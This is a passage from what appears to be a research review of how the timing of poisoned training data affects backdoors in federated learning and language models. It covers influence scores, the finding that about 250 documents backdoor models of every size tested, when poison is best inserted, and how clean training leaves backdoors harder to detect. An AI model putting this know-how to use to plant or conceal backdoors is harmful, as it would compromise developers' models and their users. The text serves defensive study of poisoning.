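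The second result is weaker evidence than the first that a short stretch early in training can have a lasting effect, as it does in the critical-period experiments. If 2,000 steps were less than 4% of training, the run lasted more than 50,000 steps, and the filter was on for at least 64% of them. That doesn't fit the paper's description of this schedule as less than half of training, or the fivefold saving in computation it reports. The result shows that 18,000 unfiltered steps in the basin did little harm, although the filtered data that came later may have made up for them.

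### Applying the scores to poison

Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate at its step so that they could compare batches on equal terms. But an example's real effect depends partly on the learning rate. In their run, the learning rate rose from near zero over the first 2,000 steps, roughly the period of high influence, and later fell along a curve, so the very first and very last examples mattered less than their scores suggest. In the worked example with a curvature of 0.05, the late example counts nine times as much as the early one, but dividing by the learning rate would make it appear to count about 90 times as much. The filter test doesn't depend on this division, so the division alone can't explain the strong early effect.

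The scores also concern error on ordinary text, so to study a backdoor, a researcher would instead use the gradient of the error on triggered prompts as the test gradient. The resulting curve could have a different shape. Removing one example at a time is a poor way to measure poison made of many similar documents. If 250 documents teach the same backdoor, removing one changes very little because the other 249 still teach it, so each could get a low score even though the backdoor would not exist without the group. Adding up the scores doesn't fully solve this, because the formula assumes small changes and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, may become less accurate for large groups of examples.

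Another difficulty is that the formula describes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Adam scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients and carries over momentum from earlier batches. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), for example, the error on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, probably because of momentum. The SGD formula does not include this delay.

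A lag of 25 steps hardly matters in a long run, but the scaling can matter a lot. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.11 between SGD-based scores and the true contributions of examples under Adam. Their method divides the credit for training among the examples instead of estimating the effect of removing one, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Wang's scores. However, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines the same removal effect that Wang and colleagues estimate. It identifies the mismatch between optimizers as the largest error from the training configuration, and derives a version of the formula for AdamW. The three periods in Pythia-410M come from uncorrected scores, so their exact shape is uncertain.

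The formula also assumes that removing an example leaves every later batch unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing an example would then change the later data as well as the parameters. A backdoor learned before this phase could therefore influence which answers the model writes and then learns from, and the formula leaves out this effect.

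### Other measures of timing

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the effect of timing more directly under AdamW. They ran the finished model over its own training batches in their original order and recorded the error on each. A lower error means the model has retained more of that batch. On the earliest batches, the model typically did about as well as on text it had never seen. Early data could still have a large influence, since it could improve a model's general abilities without the model remembering the data itself. But retention is arguably the more relevant measure for poison, because a backdoor requires the model to retain a specific response to a specific trigger.

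They predicted these curves by starting from how much each step's update contributes to the final parameters under weight decay:

contribution of step s = η(s)λ × (1 − η(s+1)λ) × … × (1 − η(T)λ).

This calculation overstated how well the model retained early batches, because later changes in the error surface also make old updates less useful. With an added term that grows with the fraction of training completed, the predicted shapes closely matched the real ones in models with up to 3.3 billion parameters.

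In one experiment, the learning rate was cut to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the model retained the most from the batches just before the cut. Ten more models were each trained with the same amount of code-rich data in a different tenth of training, and the model given this data just before the cut did best on code. The last data in a run can therefore count for less than earlier data if the learning rate has already fallen too far.

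Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used a third measure, which is how far each example's update moved a model towards its final parameters. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, this contribution was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000, a different point from the peaks of the other two measures. Near the end of training, about 8–10% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, compared with at most 1% for most of the first half.

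Their measure also uses the SGD approximation, but it includes the learning rate, which is one reason its curve looks different from Wang's. It also measures how far a batch moves the model towards its final state, rather than the effect of removing that batch. If a hundred batches contain examples of the same grammatical rule, the first may move the model a long way, yet removing it would make little difference because the model would learn the rule from the next one. The effect of removal is more useful to a defender deciding which data to remove.

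Nishida and colleagues also found that the best time depended on the subject. Literary text contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical text contributed more later. A single curve for all data doesn't show these differences.

### Influence peaks while a model is learning something related

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example matters most when the model is learning the structure the example illustrates. They measure influence at a checkpoint by making many small random changes to the parameters and recording whether the errors on two examples rise and fall together. The method doesn't require inverting the Hessian, so it works even where the error is flat.

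Their theory predicts a peak during each transition. Suppose a fraction π of the parameter settings around a checkpoint has already acquired some new distinction, and the rest have not. If acquiring it changes the error on one example by a and on another by b, the link between the two examples includes the term

π(1 − π) × a × b.

This is largest when π is one half, in the middle of the transition, and disappears once all the settings agree. The theory describes an idealised statistical learner, so Lee and colleagues tested it on networks trained by gradient descent.

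The first model studied was a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example at first helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals, but hindered that learning once the network began to separate mammals from birds.

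In an ablation test, the researchers removed the dog for 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, starting at a different point in each run. Removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm to learning about the cat, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. These times matched the peaks in measured influence. For the sparrow, the critical time came earlier. However, the researchers measured the network's error only during those 100 passes, so the test shows when the dog had the largest immediate effect, but not whether that effect lasted until the end of training.

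They followed a language model for longer in a test of induction, the ability to predict B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and gave tokens in such patterns four times their normal weight during a single window of 500 steps. All the runs had the same starting parameters and data order. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed induction or prevented the model from learning it properly. The extra weight made little difference in a window starting at step 2,000, and it made induction appear sooner in windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000.

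The early windows are somewhat like a critical period, because a temporary change disrupted learning long after it ended. But the data was not faulty, and the same emphasis became helpful a few thousand steps later. If backdoors follow this pattern, the best time to plant one would depend on the behaviour. For example, a model might most easily learn a backdoor that switches its output to German while it is learning German, and one that relies on copying while it is learning induction. Lee and colleagues did not test triggers, however. The patterns they studied also appear throughout ordinary text, so later training kept reinforcing the ability, whereas clean data would not reinforce a backdoor.

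## Poisoning at different rounds of federated learning

In federated learning, many participants compute updates on their own data, and a server combines the updates in each round. A phone keyboard, for example, can learn to predict the next word while the messages people type stay on their phones. This protects privacy, but it also helps attackers, because the server has no access to the data and in some systems can't inspect individual updates either.

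Researchers ran some of the earliest direct tests of poison timing in federated learning, partly because an attacker who controls one phone can act only in the rounds for which the server selects that phone. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, point out that Google's keyboard app trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker could stay available when most honest participants are not. The experiments are also fairly easy to run, because a researcher can switch malicious participants on or off at a chosen round without changing the rest of training, and the models are small enough to repeat this many times.

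### One round of training and averaging

At the start of round t, the server sends the shared model G(t) to a random sample of m participants out of n. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, often for one or two passes, and ends up with a slightly different model L(i). It returns the difference L(i) − G(t), and the server combines the differences:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × sum of [L(i) − G(t)] over the m participants.

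Here η is the server's learning rate, separate from the rate each participant uses on its own device. When η = n/m, the new shared model is the average of the m returned models.

Averaging dilutes poison, since one malicious participant among 100 supplies only a hundredth of the average. It also makes the combined effect of the honest participants depend on how much their updates agree. If 100 honest participants each move their copy of the model a distance of 1 in the same direction, the average also moves by 1. If their directions are unrelated, most of the movement cancels and the average moves by only about 1/√100, or 0.1.

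### Backdoors planted early and late

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained a 10-million-parameter next-word predictor on Reddit posts, treating each of 83,293 users as a participant and selecting 100 per round. In their timing test, the backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One malicious participant took part in a single round and magnified its update so that averaging would not dilute it. Such attacks worked almost perfectly straight away, but the backdoor faded as honest participants continued training.

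In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, while those planted after about round 1,000, as the model was converging, tended to last a long time. These later rounds made up 90% of the run, so only a fairly short early period was unfavourable to an attacker.

Their explanation is that early in training, the model learns common words and phrases that appear in every participant's data. Honest updates therefore point in similar directions and combine into a large update that overwrites the parameters holding the backdoor. Near convergence, what remains to learn is mostly specific to each participant. The honest updates then point in different directions and cancel out, so their average hardly changes the model and the backdoor remains.

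This experiment mainly tests whether a backdoor persists, since the magnified update could plant one in any round, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it worked better near convergence. The experiment also helps answer whether clean data can erase a backdoor without containing its trigger, which the critical-period experiments left open. The honest participants' posts would rarely have included the trigger sentence, yet training on them removed the early backdoors, apparently as a side effect of large changes to shared parameters.

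How long a backdoor lasted depended on its trigger as well as the round. Backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner, probably because honest participants' posts contained similar sentences and corrected the model directly. In a version with images, the backdoor weakened just after the attack and then grew stronger again without any more poison. A single test a few rounds after an attack could therefore be misleading.

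An attacker here would also have more chances to poison the model late in training, because most rounds are late. With 100 of 83,293 participants selected at random each round, an attacker with one phone would take part about once every 833 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about once in the first 1,000 and eleven times in the rest. Many federated systems also keep training after deployment, which adds more late chances.

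### Flipped labels before and after round 75

Tolpegin and colleagues studied a different attack, in which malicious participants give every image of one class the label of another, such as labeling airplanes as birds. This is not a backdoor attack because it uses no trigger. They measured harm by recall, the share of test images from the attacked class that the model still classifies correctly.

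The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Fifty participants, five of them malicious, each held part of the data, and the server selected five participants at random in each of 200 rounds. In one set of runs, the malicious participants took part only before round 75, which is roughly when accuracy stops rising quickly. In the other, they took part only from round 75 onwards.

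Early poison lowered recall while it lasted, but the models recovered quickly and finished at about the same recall as models without poison. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. Late poison often left the final model worse, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the last round. If that round included at least one malicious participant, final recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none. With five malicious participants among 50 and five selected at random, the chance of at least one in the last round is about 42%.

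The effects of late poisoning did not last either. Recall rose again as soon as a round had fewer malicious participants, sometimes by 40 to 60 points when the number fell by three or four. Late poisoning did more harm to the finished model because it continued until training stopped. It also lasted about 125 rounds, compared with 75 for early poisoning.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, give some evidence that the longer window doesn't explain the difference. They poisoned one class of CIFAR-10 during either the first 120 rounds or the last 60 of a 200-round run, and the shorter, later attack did more harm to the final model. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose an old task while learning a new one. Their late attack also continued until the end of training.

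### Critical periods with many participants

In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) withheld good data instead of adding bad data. Their results were quite different from those of the experiments above, which on their own suggest that a defender could mostly ignore the early rounds. The researchers trained image classifiers with 64 participants, 12 of them selected in each round. At first, every participant used only part of its data, for example 30%. At a chosen "recover round", all of them switched to their full data.

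If the switch came later than about round 20, the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was clearly lower, no matter how long training continued. The effect appeared whether the participants had similar or very different mixes of images, and it was stronger when less of the data was available at the start. But the shortage always began in round 1, so these runs can't separate the effects of its timing and duration.

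The falling learning rate could again be part of the cause. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with constant rates and still found a critical period, but those rates were between a tenth and a third of the original starting rate. They did not raise the rate when the full data arrived, a step that nearly closed the gap in Pawlak's central experiments.

They also extended Fisher information to federated learning by averaging it across participants, weighted by how much data each has. The trace of this average rose and fell much as it does in centralized training, and the evidence that it explains the lasting damage is again correlational.

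### DeFL

Two years later, *DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a defence against attacks in which malicious participants send manipulated updates to lower the model's accuracy on everything. It is strict about removing suspected attackers during the critical period and treats them more gently afterwards.

For each participant, the defence first estimates how much one training step would reduce the error through each layer of the network. This reduction is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of that layer's gradient. The estimates for all the layers form a list that describes the participant's update. Fisher information would serve a similar purpose but takes far longer to compute.

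To find the critical period, the server averages these lists across participants and adds up the layers. Call the size of this total S(t). Round t counts as critical if

[S(t) − S(t−1)] / S(t−1) ≥ 0.05,

that is, if the total has grown by at least 5% since the previous round. A rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would qualify, for example, and a rise from 2.0 to 2.04 would not.

The server uses the same lists to find suspects. It compares participants layer by layer and marks values that are far from the rest. A participant is a suspect if all its layers stand out. If no participant qualifies, the server lowers the required number of layers by one, repeating this until it has at least one suspect. It therefore flags at least one participant even in a round with no attacker.

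Because of such mistakes, DeFL excludes suspects completely only in critical rounds. It also keeps a trust score for each participant,

trust = a / (a + b),

where a and b both start at 1. Each round in which the server clears the participant adds 1 to a, and each round in which it suspects the participant adds 1 to b. Someone cleared three times and suspected once has a score of 4/6, or about 0.67. After the critical period, this score sets how much weight the participant's updates receive, so an honest participant can recover from a false accusation.

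Yan and colleagues tested DeFL with 128 participants over 200 rounds. Each round used 32 participants, four of them malicious. DeFL detected at least 97% of the malicious participants and wrongly flagged between 1% and 9% of the honest ones. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, it scored 7.5 on their measure of lost accuracy, compared with 18.3 for the next-best defence and 45.0 for a method that discards extreme values. Its best result was twelve times better than any competing defence, but in other cases the margin was small, such as 7.4 against 9.4.

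These results are better evidence for the detector than for the importance of early rounds. When the researchers raised the threshold from 5% to as much as 50%, fewer rounds counted as critical, so DeFL completely excluded suspects in fewer rounds, yet accuracy hardly changed. They attribute this to the trust scores, which keep suppressing suspects outside the critical period. The attackers were also active throughout training, so the experiment didn't compare early poisoning with late poisoning. A more direct test would completely exclude suspects only in early rounds in one run and only in late rounds in another, then compare the final models.

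*Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on overall accuracy can also be more effective when they exploit these critical periods.

DeFL might work less well against backdoors, which it was not designed to stop. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) describes how a backdoor's contribution to the updates changes when language models learn to follow instructions through federated learning. The contribution rises while the model has not yet learned the backdoor, then shrinks almost to nothing once it has, and poisoned updates then look much like clean ones. If this is right, a detector has its best chance while the model is learning the backdoor, whether that happens early or late.

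### Why the two sets of results differ

The studies tested different faults, and most of them did not give early and late poison the same chance to fade.

| Study | Fault | Affected participants | Clean training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Backdoor planted in a single round | One | After both early and late attacks |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Wrong labels for one class | 10% | About 125 rounds after early poison, none after late poison |
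| Wei and colleagues | Poisoned data for one class | 10% | 80 rounds after early poison, none after late poison |
| Yan and colleagues (2021) | Missing data | All | After every recover round |
| Yan and colleagues (2023) | Updates that lower overall accuracy | 4 of 32 per round | None |

The type of fault explains much of the disagreement. When most of the data is missing for every participant, the network may learn poor features, and Achille and colleagues found that such damage could last. The network can still learn good features if only a tenth of the participants use wrong labels for one class, because it learns from everyone else. In the original critical-period experiments, even a network with every label wrong recovered almost completely, so we should expect a network to recover from Tolpegin's early poison.

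A backdoor works as long as the model retains a specific response, which is easier when later updates are small. Early rounds can therefore matter most for the model's general ability while late rounds matter most for a backdoor.

Whether the poisoning stops matters just as much. The label-flipping experiments compare earlier poisoning that has stopped with poisoning that is still active, so they show which does more harm at the end of training, but not which would do more harm after another hundred clean rounds. Bagdasaryan's test does measure lasting harm, because honest training followed every attack, and late poisoning still did more. But the test tracked only one phrase in a small model, which is limited evidence for a general rule.

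### Later tests and the best time to start

Two more recent results suggest that poisoning works best in the middle of training. Wei and colleagues found that poison usually needs several rounds to take effect, so an attack that starts very near the end achieves little, while later clean training can undo one that stops too soon. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) varied the starting round of a backdoor attack from 1 to 450 in a 500-round run on CIFAR-10. The attack worked best when it started between about rounds 100 and 200.

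Neither result identifies a period in the middle of training when the model is unusually sensitive. Once Hao's attack began, it continued to the end, so a later start also meant less poison. The trigger depended on the state of the model when the attack began, which could explain why very early starts did worse. Hao and colleagues also report that triggers of this kind succeeded in about 77% of tests without any poisoning of the training data. Some of the difference between starting rounds may therefore come from the quality of the trigger rather than how well the model learned it.

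The same problem affects some measures of persistence. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attacked converged models for 300 rounds, then trained them for another 300 without poison. They counted the clean rounds before the attack success rate, with one prediction per triggered image, fell below 50%. A simple fixed trigger lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 but only 48 on a set of handwritten characters. One kind of trigger tuned to the model kept a success rate above 50% throughout, but its rate on CIFAR-10 had reached as much as 60% before the poisoning began, so its persistence is weak evidence that the model retained what it learned from the poison.

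Dao and colleagues also varied the server's learning rate. At a high rate, the model learned the backdoor faster than at a low rate, but also lost it faster once the attack stopped. A backdoor that is learned faster can therefore fade sooner, even when the attack begins at the same point in training.

### Differences from a single central run

Most language models are trained in one central run that uses each document once or a few times. An outsider can add documents to such a run but can't magnify the update they produce. This matters because Bagdasaryan and colleagues failed to plant a backdoor when they used ordinary poisoned data from one participant in one round. Their timing result is about how long a planted backdoor lasts, and a few web pages might not plant one.

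Federated participants also train the model repeatedly. In Tolpegin's experiment, each took part about 20 times on average and used the same data each time, so a malicious participant could keep restoring what honest training removed. A poisoned web page that appears once in pretraining can't do this, unless other poisoned pages reinforce its effect. The share of bad data was also much larger in Tolpegin's tests, where a tenth of the participants were malicious, than in Souly's, where a tiny fraction of the documents were poisoned.

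The idea that updates cancel each other out applies better to central training, but only partly. Each batch averages the gradients of many documents, and those gradients are probably less aligned once the model has learned the common patterns. However, the learning rate often falls during the same period, which weakens both new poison and the clean updates that might erase it.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied this trade-off in a central learner that used each example once. Their attacker could alter a limited number of examples anywhere in the stream to make the final model less accurate. The best positions to alter were late in the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, but early when it fell rapidly, because late examples then hardly changed the model. The learners were simple linear classifiers and the attacker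 knew the whole stream in advance, so the exact positions won't transfer to language models. But the results show that later poisoning isn't always more harmful in central training.

Wang and Chaudhuri also considered systems that people use while training continues, such as a tool that predicts share prices. An attacker of such a system cares about every intermediate model, so early damage matters even if it later fades. Federated keyboards are similar, since people may use a model before it converges. A language model in pretraining normally has no users yet, so a backdoor that disappears before release would not harm users.

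Federated learning and pretraining may differ most in what follows the late rounds. In Bagdasaryan's experiment, honest training after the attack used the same kind of data as before, so the updates continued to cancel. Pretraining is followed by midtraining and post-training, which use new data and often start with a higher learning rate. Many of the new examples teach the same unfamiliar format or task, so their updates may agree again, as they did in the early federated rounds. A backdoor inserted in the last part of pretraining could then fade much faster than the federated results suggest.

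## Experiments that move poison within a language model's training

Testing every position of the poison in pretraining would take far more compute than it does in federated learning. Souly and colleagues avoided most of this compute by studying two questions separately. They trained models from scratch with poison at random positions to find out how much poison it takes to create a backdoor. They then resumed training an existing model from its saved checkpoints to find out whether the poison's position matters.

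### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

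The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Gibberish is easy to measure by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token),

which is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a clear breakdown.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smaller one's. The number of documents needed in these experiments stayed nearly constant as datasets grew. Most earlier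 work had described poison as a percentage of the data, which implies that attackers need more documents for larger datasets.

This result is evidence about timing even though the poison was placed at random. Poisoned documents appeared about once every 48 million tokens in the smallest model's training and about once every billion in the largest's. If clean text quickly erased what each document had taught, the largest model should have needed many more of them. However, larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden some forgetting. The number needed also hardly changed in the runs with half and double the text, which are a cleaner test because the gaps between poisoned documents vary fourfold while the model stays the same size.

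Souly and colleagues tested only three totals of poisoned documents, so if the number needed to implant the backdoor had risen from 120 to 240 as models grew, it would still have appeared constant. But they also measured perplexity throughout training, and in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of them.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not carry over to other behaviours. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour, in which an agent with 4 billion parameters runs an attacker's command when it meets a rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's number, the backdoor worked in only 1.4% of tests, even with 32 tries per test. With about 500,000 documents, a comparable run reached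 20%. These were single runs, and one with about 50,000 documents scored only 0.8%, so the two low figures are too noisy to rank. Hu and colleagues also tested their agent after post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining. Part of the difference between the studies may therefore come from how well the backdoor survives post-training, not how hard the behaviour is to learn.

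### The same poison at three checkpoints

For the timing tests, Souly and colleagues used the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and counted each triggered output as a single try. They planted it in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published its checkpoints and the optimizer's internal state. With these, Souly and colleagues could resume the original training at a chosen step almost exactly. The original run lasted 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 text sequences.

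Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on up to ten batches in which every sequence was poisoned. In ordinary training, the model has read less clean text at step 35,000 than at step 142,000, and the learning rate is higher. To separate these two factors, they trained all three checkpoints at the learning rate the original run had used at step 142,000. Any remaining difference between the checkpoints would have to come from the state of the model itself.

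All three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate after about four poisoned batches, with almost no difference between them. The results were similar when each checkpoint kept its original learning rate, although the earliest checkpoint then varied more from run to run.

This is evidence against a steady change in how easily the model learns from poisoned data over the last three quarters of pretraining. If the model had become harder to change, it should have needed more poison at step 142,000. If checkpoints become easier to change once the learning rate has fallen, as the research on overtraining suggested, the last checkpoint should have needed less.

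However, the test could have missed a fairly large difference. Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, many times the number of documents that backdoored the models trained from scratch. If one checkpoint needed 100 well-spaced examples and another needed 300, both might take about four batches when every batch contains 1,024.

A separate experiment at the halfway checkpoint gives a reason to suspect this. Souly and colleagues varied how much of each poisoned batch was poison (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). For a given number of poisoned examples, the spacing between poisoned batches made little difference. But when each batch contained a higher share of poison, the models had to see more poisoned examples before the attack worked. Souly and colleagues think that a model may need a certain number of successive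 updates on poison, however many poisoned examples each update contains. About 2,000 poisoned sequences are spread over four batches at 50% but twenty at 10%. If this explanation is right, a test with four full batches of poison may mostly measure the minimum number of updates, which could be the same at every checkpoint even if the number of examples needed at a realistic density was not.

It might also explain why the original learning rates made so little difference. In their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, by contrast, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

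The larger gap is at the beginning of training. The earliest checkpoint comes from 24% of the way through the run, when any critical period would probably be over. In Wang and colleagues' influence calculations on a smaller Pythia model, the early peak lasted roughly 2,000 steps. None of Souly's timing tests included poison in the first few thousand steps, so they can't rule out an unusual effect there. A test that early would need careful design, because if the poisoning failed at step 1,000, that might only mean the model did not yet know any German.

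### How the backdoor fades during further pretraining

The three-checkpoint test measures acquisition. To measure persistence, Souly and colleagues trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five poisoned batches, then continued the original run on clean text for about 1,000 more steps, until it finished. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps.

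Under a logarithmic decline, each tenfold increase in clean training removes the same number of percentage points. For example, a hypothetical backdoor that starts at 100% and loses 5 points per tenfold increase would be at 85% after 1,000 steps and 75% after 100,000. If the effect of poison from step 35,000 declined this way over the remaining 108,000 steps, much of it could survive to the end of pretraining.

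Souly and colleagues did not run that test, and the extrapolation is doubtful. Their clean training used the lowest learning rates of the run, where each update changes the model least. Clean updates after step 35,000 would be larger and might erase more. A curve measured over 1,000 steps also does not reliably predict the next 100,000.

In three longer tests from the halfway checkpoint, the researchers poisoned the model until it switched to German almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The three models differed only in how densely and how often the poison had appeared, yet they lost the backdoor at different speeds. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore couldn't predict how long a backdoor would last from its success rate just after insertion, or even from its first few hundred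 steps of decline. Souly and colleagues decline to draw a rule from only three cases.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model still wrote English on ordinary prompts, but it sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. These errors disappeared quickly during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

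Poisoning earlier has an advantage for an attacker. The clean training that follows weakens the backdoor but can also make what is left of it harder to find, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is less likely to stumble on a backdoor that responds to a single phrase than on one that responds to many similar phrases. Standard benchmarks would have been little help, since the poisoned model's scores stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model's.

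### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short, so Souly and colleagues could try more arrangements of the poisoned data. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, and trained it to comply with them when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they included a matching clean one in which the model refuses a harmful request that has no trigger. The rest of the data was harmless instructions and answers.

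With everything shuffled together, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. An automated search for a formula that fits the results gave

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 40, it gives 85% and 84%. Many other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact form means little, but it shows how small the effect of dilution was.

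The order of the training examples mattered more than how diluted the poison was. The researchers kept the learning rate constant and moved all the poisoned examples, along with their matching refusals, to the start or the end of the run. The attack worked best when these examples were spread evenly. Putting them at the end worked about as well with at least 100 poisoned examples, but failed with fewer.

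The appendix is inconsistent about poison at the start of fine-tuning. Its text says that 20 poisoned examples are enough at the start but not at the end, and calls this surprising. Two of its figure captions say that poison at the start is mostly ineffective. Both could be true if 20 early examples leave a backdoor that is detectable but far from reliable. This is a guess, and even if it is right, it is unclear how useful early poison is to an attacker.

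Some conclusions don't depend on the disputed claim. Fine-tuning is path-dependent, since the same examples gave different results in different orders. Implanting the backdoor at the end of training also took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. This comparison, which involves only late poison, suggests that clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

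Oddly, a few thousand harmless instructions had this effect, while 107,000 steps of pretraining had no visible effect in Pythia. One reason may be that the Pythia test was coarse. Another may be that pretraining text is extremely varied, while the fine-tuning data trains the model to respond in one narrow way, which may move it further from the new behaviour.

Spreading the poison out probably works better for a simpler reason, which is that the model gets more updates from it. With 32 examples per batch, a block of 20 poisoned examples and 20 matching refusals fills little more than one batch, so it produces only about two updates. Shuffled into a dataset of 10,000, the same 20 poisoned examples would fall into nearly 20 different batches. A block with 100 poisoned examples produces about seven updates, which may be why late poison starts to work at around that size. This fits the idea that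 a model needs a minimum number of successive updates. The number of updates can't explain a difference between poison at the start and poison at the end, because those blocks are the same size.

Whether late poison could match evenly spread poison also depended on the learning rate schedule, even with the same model and data. When the learning rate fell linearly towards the end of the run, evenly spread poison worked as before, but late poison became ineffective because the last steps were tiny. The influence formula predicts this, since an example's initial effect is proportional to the learning rate at its step.

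### Clean data that strengthens poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make poison stronger, which may be another reason scattered poison succeeds. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples that linked a user's name with answers in German had no effect by themselves on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, without the name, the model answered that user in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training for equally long on the poison alone did not produce the effect.

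They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attach the new behaviour to either, and it tends to choose the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out. If there are P poisoned and C clean examples, the model predicts that the trigger produces a share

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

of the full behaviour. Here q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while a and c set how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give about 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the figure stays at 3%.

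This mechanism probably doesn't explain Souly's ordering results. The clean examples that most closely matched the poison, refusals of harmful requests without a trigger, moved with it to the start or the end. Every arrangement therefore kept the contrast between the two, and the shuffled runs mostly mixed in unrelated instructions.

This complicates any comparison between training phases. A poisoned question-and-answer pair would have many similar clean examples around it in midtraining but few among ordinary web pages. If it worked better in midtraining, the reason could be those similar examples rather than its position in training. However, Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and in their experiments the effect weakened again when a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, which is normal for pretraining poison.

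### Removal by later fine-tuning

When Souly and colleagues put the poison at the start of a long fine-tuning run, about 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. At 32 examples per batch, that is about 3,100 steps (a caption gives 32,000, which doesn't fit the batch size). Pythia kept a substantial part of its backdoor through a comparable number of steps of clean pretraining. The two tests used different models, behaviours and learning rates, so we can't conclude that clean fine-tuning is better than clean pretraining at removing a backdoor.

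They also tried to remove the language-switch backdoor by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, which had learned it during pretraining, 2,000 examples reduced the rate almost to zero. First training Pythia on 52,000 examples of following general instructions made no difference to this result.

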